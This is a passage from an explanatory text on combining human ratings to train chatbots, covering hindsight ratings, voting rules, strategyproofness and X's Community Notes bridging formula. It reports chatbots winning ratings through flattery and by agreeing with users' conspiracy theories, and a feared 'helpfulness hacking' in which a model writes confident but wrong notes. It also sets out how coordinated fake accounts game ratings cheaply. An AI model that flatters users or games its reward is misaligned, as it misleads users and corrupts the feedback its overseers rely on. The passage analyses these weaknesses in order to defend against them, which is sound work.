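Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why it should help to have people rate advice after they know the outcome. When people rate advice on the spot, they are rating their forecast of how it will work out, and the advice itself influences that forecast. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by making the user more optimistic, without improving the outcome. Once the user knows the outcome, that optimism no longer raises the rating.

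Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model wrote a plausible account of what happened after the user took the advice, and the rater read it before scoring the advice. They tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Models trained on these ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ones, including in tests with people. The tasks were quite simple, with a clear standard for what each customer wanted. A simulated account of what happens between two sisters would be much more speculative.

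The closest evidence on real outcomes again comes from Claude's users. When a conversation contained signs that the user had acted on the chatbot's value judgements, or had sent the message it drafted, the share of thumbs-up was below average instead of above it. This seems to reflect hindsight, but the evidence is partly circular. The researchers often recognised these cases because the user had come back and expressed regret, and people who have just done that don't usually give a thumbs-up. Users who were pleased with the outcome may never have returned to mention it.

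People who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it kept rating their conversations above average. Some had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships over conspiracy theories that the chatbot had agreed with, and most still believed them. Hindsight ratings work only if users learn from later events that the advice was bad. Otherwise, the company still has to check the facts.

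A company could randomly select users who agree to a follow-up and ask them a single question, such as whether they are still glad they sent the message. The right delay depends on the subject. A programmer knows within a day whether the code runs, while the freelancer may hear nothing from the tax office for two years. Many people won't answer, and those whose results were disastrous may be especially likely or unlikely to reply. Even so, a few hundred replies for each type of advice would show where first impressions are least reliable.

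### Changing the training data

Once a company knows where ratings don't match the quality of the answers, it can reweight the ratings or replace them. The method that works depends on which answers people preferred when the user was wrong.

People sometimes prefer corrections, but the data contain so few of these cases that the reward model has mostly learned that agreeing gets higher ratings. Reweighting the data, for example by counting each rating of an answer to a mistaken user five times, helps the reward model learn the exception. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend this kind of audit and reweighting. It would suit data like Community Alignment's, where people faced with invalid moral claims slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

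In the made-up audit above, reweighting would make things worse. Users who were wrong preferred flattery by 80% to 60%, so counting their ratings five times would strengthen the reward model's preference for flattery. Counting the votes differently wouldn't help either if every group of users likes the wrong answer. Because the ratings themselves are the problem, the company has to replace them, for example by labeling the 100 flattering answers 0 and the 100 corrections 1, regardless of how users rated them.

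Hindsight ratings allow a less drastic correction. Suppose 200 users liked messages that the chatbot drafted for family arguments, and a week later only 110 of them are still glad they sent theirs. The company can then give similar thumbs-up a label of 0.55 instead of 1. The usual loss function works just as well with fractions, and the reward model learns to predict how people will feel in a week. Giving every family message the lower label would also penalize the good ones. It would be better to split the messages first, for example by whether the chatbot had brought up the other person's side of the story, and calculate a separate label for each group.

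Nobody can check millions of ratings by hand, so a second model would have to extend the annotators' labels to the rest of the data. That model will make mistakes too, and Meta's graders disagreed with one another on roughly a quarter of answers. A company can limit the effect of these errors by replacing ratings only in subjects where the audit found a clear gap. Users remain the best judges of other things, such as whether a joke was funny or an explanation made sense to them.

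## Combining the ratings of people who disagree

People can tell whether a joke made them laugh, but they laugh at different jokes. A company that trains one model for everybody has to combine their conflicting ratings into one score for each answer, which a single reward model already does. It simply averages thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the result is less obvious for comparisons between two answers, such as annotators' choices and Arena votes.

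### What a reward model does with disagreement

Suppose people compare three answers, A, B and C, to the same question. Of every 100 people, 55 prefer A to B and B to C, while 45 prefer B to C and C to A. A therefore beats B by 55 to 45, and it beats C by the same margin. Now give each answer two points for a first place and one for a second:

A: 55 × 2 = 110
B: 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145
C: 45 × 1 = 45

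The *Borda count* scores each answer by the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on comparisons from a mixed population ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. The proof assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared and that the model can give each answer any score.

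*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model predicts as many wins for each answer as the data contain. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so the answer with more actual wins must end up with the higher score. In the example, the best fit puts B about 0.53 above A, and the reward model predicts that A beats B only 37% of the time, although A actually wins 55%. One score per answer can't fit all three pairs, and B's wins in every comparison with C outweigh its narrow loss to A.

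Every rater thinks C is worse than B, but how often C appears determines whether A or B wins. Without C, A wins. If the company draws the two answers in each comparison at random, B overtakes A once C appears more than about 22% as often as each of the others. The choice of which answers to show raters can therefore change the winner even if the raters' opinions stay the same.

This can easily happen by accident, because chatbots tend to write the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, so that five versions of C count about as much as one. Someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies. Even with this remedy, a single C is enough to make B win in this example.

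B may still be a reasonable winner, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of people rank A last. The Borda count favours answers that most people can accept over answers that divide them, though critics say this rewards bland answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts it as a failure that the rule may not choose an answer that beats every other one head to head, as A does here.

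A company can also change its voting rule without noticing, through a step that looks like data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. A then wins both its contests, B wins one and C none, so the reward model ranks A first.

Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, so they can't set each answer's score independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. The proof constructs a special case, so it doesn't show that this happens often.

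Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers satisfaction by one point for 80% of users and raises it by ten points for the other 20%. Average satisfaction rises by 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of users prefer the answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone, however many it has. A thumbs-up has the same weakness, since people tap the same button whether an answer helped them pay for college or was mildly pleasant.

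### Mean, median, caps and the worst-off group

Scores on a scale carry more information and give the company a choice of rules. Suppose 100 honest raters score a plain answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then 30 coordinated accounts give the plain answer 0 and the flattering one 1:

mean for the plain answer: (100 × 0.7 + 30 × 0) / 130 = 0.54
mean for the flattering answer: (100 × 0.6 + 30 × 1) / 130 = 0.69

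The order of the means has reversed, and 11 accounts would have been enough to reverse it. The medians are still 0.7 and 0.6, because the middle rating still comes from an honest rater. The attacker would need about 100 accounts, one for each honest rater, to move the medians.

Suppose instead that there is no attack and the honest raters disagree. All 100 still give the plain answer 0.7, but 60 give the flattering answer 0.8 and 40 give it 0.2. The flattering answer now has a median of 0.8 and a mean of 0.56, so it beats the plain answer by median but not by mean. Its median would be the same if the 40 had given it 0. The median resists the attack because it doesn't depend on how extreme a minority's scores are, so it also doesn't reflect how strongly 40 honest people object.

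The mean doesn't reliably protect against flattery either, because the ratings themselves will favor it if enough people like it enough. If the 40 had given the flattering answer 0.6, its mean would be 0.72 and it would win under both rules.

A company can't simply apply the median to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If these are scored as ones and zeros, the median is whichever score the majority gave, so an answer with 51% approval gets the same score as one with 99%.

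Another possibility is to cap how far one person can move a score. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) develops a rule under which removing any one rater changes each item's score by at most a chosen amount, L. The mean and the median don't meet this requirement. The median fails when hardly anyone has rated an item, because a single malicious rater can then set its score. The helmet claim has much the same problem, because its 200 fake ratings outnumber its 20 ordinary ones.

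Their basic tool is a median with a brake on it. Given the scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the item's score is the z that minimises:

z² / (2L) + |z − s₁| + |z − s₂| + …

Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards a neutral 0 and has less effect as ratings accumulate. One rater can raise an unrated item's score to at most L, two raters can raise it to at most 2L, and so on.

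With L = 0.01, the capped median picks the plain answer in both cases. In the honest disagreement, 60 people pull the flattering answer up and 40 pull it down. The net pull is 20 people at 0.01 each, so the answer scores 0.2. The score is low more because there are few raters than because the method protects the 40. With ten times as many people in the same proportions, the score returns to 0.8 and the flattering answer wins again.

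A company that wants to protect minorities could instead judge each answer by the score it gets from the group that likes it least. This protects the 40 objectors, since the flattering answer now scores 0.2. But if the 30 coordinated accounts count as a group, the plain answer scores 0 and the attack succeeds. Even a single fake account could do this if it counted as a group by itself. The company therefore has to define the groups in advance, using something an attacker can't easily choose, and set a minimum group size.

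| Rule | 30 coordinated accounts | Honest disagreement, 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Flattering (0.69 to 0.54) | Plain (0.70 to 0.56) |
| Median | Plain (0.70 to 0.60) | Flattering (0.80 to 0.70) |
| Capped median, L = 0.01 | Plain (0.70 to 0.60) | Plain (0.70 to 0.20) |
| Worst-off group | Flattering (0.60 to 0) | Plain (0.70 to 0.20) |

The capped median looks best here, but a tight cap also limits how much each honest rater can change a score. With L = 0.001, the 200 fake accounts could move the helmet claim by at most 0.2, but it would take 700 honest people to raise a good answer from 0 to 0.7. Any cap also needs to be combined with account checks.

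Allouah and colleagues also correct for harsh and generous raters. Their full method, Mehestan, uses items that two people have both scored to estimate how each person uses the scale, converts everyone's scores to a common scale, and then takes the capped median. In simulations with 150 raters and 300 items, the cap helped against malicious raters and reduced accuracy only slightly when there were none. When each person had rated very few items, a simpler median did better because raters had too few items in common to compare.

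A milder version of the worst-off rules maximises average satisfaction while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the estimated preferences of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Under standard pooled training, some annotators would have been worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. A floor removed the worst harms, but average satisfaction fell as the floor rose. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people whose wishes conflicted with everyone else's.

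A floor gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. The extra weight is intended, but it also gives people a reason to appear unhappier than they are.

### Rules that make lying pointless

A rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by rating dishonestly, whatever the others do. Suppose five people say how long a chatbot's answers should be, and they want 50, 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. The mean is 210, but the person who wants 300 can raise it to exactly 300 by asking for 750. The median is 200, and it stays there if that person asks for any number above 200. Asking for fewer than 200 would move the median further from 300, so that person can't gain by lying.

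The Borda count isn't strategyproof. In the earlier example, B beat A by 145 points to 110. If 36 of A's 55 supporters pretend to like C better than B, B drops to 109 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that standard training on comparisons gives annotators this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want the trained model to suit their own tastes. In one example, two raters care about different features, say accuracy for one and jokes for the other. Answer a scores ½ on both features, and answer b scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on jokes. A method that maximises total satisfaction picks a, because its total is 1 and b's is ¾. But if the rater who cares about accuracy pretends to dislike jokes as much as the other rater likes them, the scores for jokes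 cancel out. The totals become ½ for a and ¾ for b, so the method picks b, which is better for the rater who lied and worse for the other.

They prove that a single dishonest rater can make the result of one method designed for people with different preferences almost worthless to the group, however many honest raters there are. The dishonest rater does this by pretending to care intensely about a feature that doesn't matter to anybody. A method that maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off rater isn't strategyproof either.

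Full protection can also greatly reduce how satisfied raters are on average. In the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. With the 40 contractors behind InstructGPT, that would be 2.5%. The reason is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. In the version used here, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and both options may be bad.

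Kleine Buening and colleagues get round this by narrowing the problem and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method first estimates, for each rater, how much that person values each of d features of an answer. Since the estimates are uncertain, it keeps a range of plausible values for each one. It then takes the median across raters, feature by feature, for every combination of plausible values. Finally, it chooses the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable of those medians. With n comparisons from each of k raters, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are:

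gain from lying: at most κ√(d/n)
loss of average satisfaction: at most √(d/k) + κ′k√(d/n)

κ is large if a rater's comparisons miss much of what the model might do, and κ′ is large if they miss the best behaviour. The √(d/k) term is the extra loss from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as raters are added. The last term grows with the number of raters, so keeping it constant while doubling k takes four times as many comparisons from each person. These are upper limits, so real losses may be smaller.

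The guarantees depend on two strong assumptions: that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, and that the company can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Features of chatbot answers often can't be adjusted separately, since a short answer can't contain every caveat. The method also needs many comparisons from each person. A chatbot user who gives about two ratings a month would supply only about 24 a year, and a thumbs-up doesn't compare one answer with another.

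Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that ordinary pooled training can be strategyproof. The conclusions differ mainly because, in their analysis, the trained model reproduces a split vote on average, as if it chose a random rater for each question and followed that person's preference. If your vote only affects how often the model gives each answer, you can't gain by voting for the one you like less. The result no longer holds if the company trains the model to always give the top-scoring answer. It also requires that raters never choose by mistake and that the training questions resemble those the model will face.

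Following random raters can do very badly when a few people care intensely and everyone else leans slightly the other way, as with the Pell Grant. The losses were limited on the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested, including Community Alignment. Following random raters also gives attackers influence in proportion to their numbers. The 30 coordinated accounts, out of 130, would decide 23% of answers. That is better than the mean, under which they won every time, but worse than the median, under which they achieved nothing.

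Companies can also try to pay raters for honesty or learn which raters to trust. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that existing methods that adjust each rater's weight over time mostly assume raters are truthful, and that earlier payment schemes dealt with only one rater at a time.

Strategyproof rules don't stop fake accounts. Someone who runs 30 accounts may have no reason to exaggerate with any of them, but still has 30 votes.

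### How much satisfaction a rule can lose

Every rule fails somewhere, so it helps to compare their worst failures. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) does this with a measure called *distortion*. It starts from a ratio, which is the average satisfaction users would get from the best possible model divided by the average they get from the trained model. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can reach for any population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users could be getting only half the average satisfaction that was possible.

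The answer depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they like more. If somebody picks their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, β is log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) ≈ 2.34

Even unlimited data may not show which answer has the highest average satisfaction. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues imagine that a small minority loves one answer and gets nothing from the rest, while everyone else is slightly happier with any of the others. They choose the size of the minority so that every comparison comes out 50–50. The minority's favorite then has the highest average satisfaction, but the data looks the same for every answer.

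*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for an answer, or a random mix of answers, that no alternative beats on average, instead of scoring each answer. In the A, B and C example it would always choose A, which beats both others. If a majority preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would mix all three.

Standard training with a reward model has a weaker guarantee. If there is no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, the distortion is at most the square of the figure above, or about 5.5. Companies usually keep the new model close to the old one, and then the distortion can grow exponentially with β, or be unlimited, depending on which pairs of answers people see. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena's ranking uses the same formula and shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the top model isn't necessarily the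 one that satisfies the average user most.

These figures all describe the worst case. Ordinary hesitation improves the result, because people who barely prefer one option vote almost at random and their votes partly cancel out. Suppose 55 people rate A 1.0 and B 0.9, while the other 45 rate A 0 and B 1.0. B has the higher average, at 0.945 to 0.55. If everyone always voted for their favourite, A would win 55 to 45. With β at 4.6, however, A's supporters choose it only 61% of the time, while B's choose it 99% of the time. A's share of the vote falls to 34%, and B wins.

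The company can also avoid some of the problem by giving different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the best possible guarantee to every group that the company names in advance, even if the groups overlap and each person makes only one comparison. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. Under Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mix, the best option for the worst-served group was 1.28 times as good as what that group got. With the new method, the ratio was 1.08. However, if an AI model were trained this way, a group of users who like flattery would presumably get more of it.

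### One answer, one rater

All these rules require several people to have judged the same answers. A chatbot usually writes each answer for one person, who is the only one who might rate it. The median of a single rating is just that rating, so there is no minority to protect or outlier to ignore. Rules based on approval shared by opposed groups have the same problem.

A standard reward model avoids the problem by learning from similar answers, but it also averages over the people who rated them. To use a rule other than averaging, the company has to pool the ratings itself. It could sort answers by what they do, such as correcting a mistaken user or agreeing with one, and calculate each person's approval rate for each type. Those rates form a scale, so their median is meaningful again. With only one or two ratings per person, however, most rates would be 0, ½ or 1. Averaging within larger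 groups, such as countries, and then taking the median or minimum across groups would give steadier results, but it would protect only the groups the company had thought of.

The size of the pool matters too. In a pool of all answers about product safety, other ratings would far outnumber the 200 fake helmet ratings, but readers could learn nothing about that helmet from the pool's score. If the pool is narrow enough for its score to reflect the claim itself, the rival's accounts are in the majority again.

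A more flexible approach describes each person's taste with a few numbers, such as how much they value brevity or warmth, and uses everyone's ratings to learn which features matter. Wojtowicz and colleagues used 15 features for the Community Alignment annotators. Once the company has estimated these numbers for each person, it can predict how all of them would rate any answer and combine the predictions using any rule. But two ratings a month are too few to estimate 15 numbers reliably, and a rule that resists dishonest ratings can't correct bad predictions.

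Multiple ratings from the same person are especially valuable. If a comparison splits 50–50, raters may be indifferent, or two camps may feel strongly in opposite directions. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain conditions, because people in a camp answer consistently and indifferent people don't. To compare a person's answers, the company has to record which ratings came from the same person, at least under a pseudonym.

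The alternative is to collect new ratings by showing the same answers to many people. Having 100 people judge each of 1,000 answers takes 100,000 ratings, so the company would want to focus on the answers where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to find these answers without knowing who rated what. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and a wide range suggests that raters disagree or are applying different standards.

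They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. When they trained one version of the model on each set of judgements, the answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When they mixed the two sets without labels, the figure fell to 53%, which suggests that something other than the answers was affecting the ratings. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range also made the model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for one of their models when it scored answers this way. This scoring lowered accuracy in judging helpfulness only from 68% to 66%.

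Like annotators, these new raters didn't ask the question, so they can better judge whether an answer was rude or one-sided than whether it solved the user's problem.

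## Counting only agreement between opposed groups

*Bridging* means scoring an item by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree with each other. If all of an item's support comes from one camp, a thousand more votes from that camp barely raise its score, while a few from the other camp can raise it a lot. The best-studied example is Community Notes, the system X uses to add short corrections and context to misleading posts.

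X launched Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when the company was still called Twitter. Volunteers write the notes, usually a sentence or two with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The first version displayed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings. People tended to favour notes from their own political side, so X adopted a bridging formula instead (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, 2026). Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced or tested similar systems.

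### How the formula works

X counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The formula predicts each rating from five numbers:

predicted rating = m + l + s + v × w

Here m is the overall mean, l is the rater's leniency, s is the note's score, v is the rater's viewpoint and w is the note's viewpoint. Viewpoints are positions on a line with 0 in the middle. The product v × w is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they lean opposite ways, which lowers it. The score s includes only support that the other terms can't explain, and X uses it to decide whether to display the note.

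Nobody tells the system who is on the left or the right. It works out all the numbers from the ratings, by making this total as small as possible:

Σ(actual − predicted)² + λ₁Σ(m² + l² + s²) + λ₂Σ(v² + w²)

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the ratings, and the other two are penalties that keep the fitted numbers small. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) give λ₁ as 0.15 and λ₂ as 0.03. The penalty is heavier for large scores than for large viewpoints, so the fitted model attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. On X, a rater's estimated viewpoint closely matches their politics, with negative numbers on the left and positive ones on the right.

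This technique is called *matrix factorisation*, and streaming services made it famous. They use the match between viewer and film, the v × w part, to recommend films to each person. Community Notes discards the match and keeps what people with different tastes agree on.

A simplified case shows the effect. Leave out the penalties, and set m and l to zero. Eight raters at viewpoint −0.5 give a partisan note 1, and two raters at +0.5 give it 0. A balanced note averages 0.7 on each side. If we plot the ratings against the raters' viewpoints and draw the best straight line through them, the slope is w and the height at the centre is s:

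| | Eight raters at −0.5 | Two raters at +0.5 | Mean | Height at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Balanced note | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The partisan note has the higher mean, but the balanced one has the higher bridging score. Another 8,000 admirers at −0.5 would raise the partisan note's mean to almost 1 but leave its bridging score at 0.5, because the line already passes through their ratings. When the two sides are equally far from the centre, as here, the bridging score is the average of the two sides' mean ratings, so each side counts equally however many raters it has.

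X displays a note if s is above 0.40. The formula subtracts m and l before this threshold applies, and both averaged 0.17 in the January 2025 data, so the equivalent threshold in the example is about 0.74. Even the balanced note would fall just short of that. According to Truong and colleagues, w must also be between −0.5 and 0.5, which rules out the partisan note, whose w is −1.

Unlike plain thumbs ratings, the formula corrects for lenient raters. If someone calls every note helpful, their leniency term, l, is high, and their approval adds little to any note's score.

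The penalty on s also pulls a note's score toward 0, most strongly when the note has few ratings. It has the same effect as adding imaginary raters at the centre, each of whom would set the score at 0. X's published figures imply about ten of these raters per note (0.15 times an average of 69 ratings). If the two sides rate in equal numbers, a note that would score 0.6 from its real raters alone scores 0.40 after 20 ratings and 0.57 after 200.

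### Few notes get through, and they are late

By late January 2025, volunteers had written 1.85 million notes. About 60% of ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of notes had reached helpful status. Another 4.0% had reached unhelpful status, and the remaining 88.1% still needed more ratings or more agreement. These figures come from *Gaming Consensus* (2026), by Selvam, Baxter and colleagues at Stanford and X.

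Mohammadi and colleagues found that, of the posts with at least one proposed note, only 13.55% ever got one that reached helpful status. Those notes took an average of 26 hours to appear. They cite another study in which the average delay was 15 hours, and a post had typically reached 80% of its audience by the time its note appeared. Popular posts don't necessarily do better. Donald Trump's 2023 post of his police mugshot attracted 90 notes, more than any other post in their data, but none reached helpful status.

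The notes that get through seem to be good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. It also cites estimates that reposts drop by 46% once a note is attached and that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. But a note can't undo the spread that came before it. The accuracy figure covers only one subject and doesn't show how many accurate notes the system held back. For the 2024 US election, one campaign group put the share of accurate notes held back at 74%.

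Nobody knows for certain which notes in real data deserved to appear, so Truong and colleagues simulated raters and notes, set how helpful each note truly was, and ran X's published code on the ratings. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the system missed 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it missed roughly 40% or more of the helpful notes.

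Honest raters could make this much worse. When some were far more lenient than others, the system missed over 80% of helpful notes. When the notes were highly polarised, nearly 80% of those it published fell short of the standard. Both kinds of error increased when people mostly rated notes from their own side, and decreased when they mostly rated the other side's. Bridging therefore depends on people rating things they don't expect to like, which app users rarely do unless asked.

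The errors were often small, though. In the mildest conditions, the published notes were on average about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared.

### Blocking agreement and faking it

Because a note needs support from both sides, a group can block it by withholding one side's support. Truong and colleagues simulated raters who marked down every helpful note that leaned a particular way. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, the system published none of the notes they targeted, while notes that leaned the other way were unaffected. When raters were more polarised, or stuck to one side's notes, a group as small as 5% could block nine in ten of the notes it targeted.

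X tries to exclude such people by dropping raters whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulations, this worked while they were rare. When there were enough of them to change the outcomes, their ratings matched those outcomes and the filter no longer excluded them.

People have tried this on the real Community Notes system. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had already reached helpful status and lost it after about a day. The reporters found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and one other. They couldn't show that the campaign caused the change, since notes also lose their status when ordinary readers disagree with them.

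Getting a bad note published takes more planning, because the note needs apparent support from both sides. But the formula infers people's viewpoints only from their past ratings, so a single attacker can build up accounts that look like political opponents and have them all approve the same note. Selvam and colleagues simulated this on X's data. Fewer than ten ratings could lift up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold. The figure was 7.0% when the fake accounts were limited to the more moderate viewpoints achieved in the simulation. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be lifted over the threshold with so few ratings.

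The estimated cost for one note is:

ratings × accounts per rating × price of an account + ratings × price of a rating
= 10 × 1 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50

The $3 covers a month of phone service, since each account needs a verified phone number. The 5 cents covers ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. The estimate also includes the cost of predicting how the formula will treat a note, which is close to zero because X publishes its code and data.

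This estimate is probably too low for a single note done by hand, because it leaves out the ratings each account needs to establish its viewpoint. The simulation used 100 per account, which at 5 cents each would add $50 for ten accounts, although an attacker could automate the work or reuse the accounts. The estimate also covers only the core formula. X has other safeguards, including a search for accounts that keep rating the same notes, a check that leaves out the most active 0.1% of raters, and a requirement for at least four helpful ratings from each side of the centre.

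Selvam and colleagues also found that an unhelpful rating can occasionally *raise* a note's score. Suppose a group of raters at −0.5 all give a note 1, and nobody else has rated it. A flat line fits these ratings, so the height at the centre is 1. Then somebody at −1 gives it 0. The best line now climbs from 0 at −1 to 1 at −0.5, and at that slope it reaches 2 at the centre. The low rating from the far left makes the note look right-leaning, so the formula predicts even more support from the centre and the right, where nobody has rated it. The penalties keep the real score far below 2, but it can still go up. The requirement for four helpful ratings from each side should stop a note with such one-sided support from appearing.

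X's main new defence is to check each note's score against ratings it has requested. Most people rate notes they happen to see or go looking for, but X also sends some contributors notifications and shows them a feed of notes that need ratings. It now recalculates each note's score from the requested ratings alone, and doesn't display the note if the result differs too much from the overall score. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, so if X asks 1% of raters, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts, which would cost $3,000 instead of $30.

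A chatbot company could easily copy this defence, which works with any aggregation rule. But X's version only stops notes from appearing, so it doesn't help a good note that a campaign has pushed below the threshold.

Another option is to give more weight to raters who have shown good judgement. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the formula gives every rater equal influence after adjusting for ideology. The paper proposes a version that takes quality into account, partly to resist manipulation.

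### Using agreement as a reward

Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn made a broader case for bridging in 2023, as a way to counter destructive division in online rankings and in governance. They argued that when a platform promotes whatever gets the most reactions, people learn that attacking the other side gets their posts promoted, while promoting what both sides value gives people a reason to write for both. The same reasoning should apply to a chatbot, which adapts to its reward much faster than people do.

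In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) at X and several universities propose a way to do this, which they call *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. A reward model predicts how various types of people would rate a new note. The system then applies the bridging formula to those predicted ratings and uses the resulting score, s, as the reward. Because the ratings are predicted, this also avoids the problem that a chatbot's answer usually has only one rater.

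The reward model still has to learn from real people whose viewpoints are known. X's raters have given about 115 ratings each on average, and many of them have rated the same notes. Chatbot users rate too rarely for a company to infer their viewpoints this way, so it would probably need to recruit a panel with a range of views and show everyone the same answers.

Li and colleagues present a research agenda without experiments. They expect two problems. A model might learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It might also end up writing in a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest giving it extra reward for trying new approaches.

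Some evidence suggests that predicted ratings can help choose between notes. De and colleagues describe a system called Supernotes, in which a language model reads the existing notes on a post and writes several new ones. A second model predicts how a varied jury would rate each new note, and the system picks the best. Contributors rated the chosen notes as significantly more helpful than the best notes written by people. But choosing among a few drafts gives much less opportunity to exploit errors in the predictions than training does, so this result doesn't show whether the predicted ratings would work as a training reward.

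The largest use so far is on X. Since September 2025, X has let AI programs submit notes, which people then rate as usual. X's own program, the Community Writer, uses two versions of the Grok model, one of them further trained on Community Notes data. It writes up to three drafts with each version and uses another model to pick the most promising. Other models reject drafts that are likely to fail. The program deletes a submitted note if its early ratings are poor.

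In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, while using only 22% of people's ratings. It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from training. Miller and colleagues say the training used information about what people had found helpful, but the reward may not have been the bridging score, and the filtering would raise the success rate even without training.

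A model can also write notes that appeal to both sides without a special reward. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a note writer from prompts, web searches and quality checks, and ran it on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave the AI's notes better ratings on average. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among neutral raters and smaller among right-leaning raters.

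Yet fewer of the AI's notes reached helpful status, 13% compared with 18% for people's. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes often came later and had a median of 22 ratings, while people's had 51. The formula scores notes with few ratings conservatively, which put the AI's notes at a disadvantage. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than people's, 0.21 to 0.18.

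R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) gives a comparison more favorable to AI. Over seven months, 18% of AI notes reached helpful status, more than double the rate for people. But AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already asked about, whereas people can write a note on any post, so the two groups weren't doing the same task. Li and Bakker's comparison is fairer because it accounts for the difference in posts.

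All these comparisons measure approval, and none included an expert check of whether the AI's notes were true. If AI writers learn to sound more reliable than they are, much of the system will be affected. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. People rate each note before the public sees it, but a chatbot's answer goes straight to the user, so a company that trained a chatbot on predicted agreement would discover the problem only after users had seen its answers.

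No one appears to have published a test of a general chatbot trained on a bridging score. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also calls its method "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but that method learns from citations and does not use bridging.

### Flattery that both sides like

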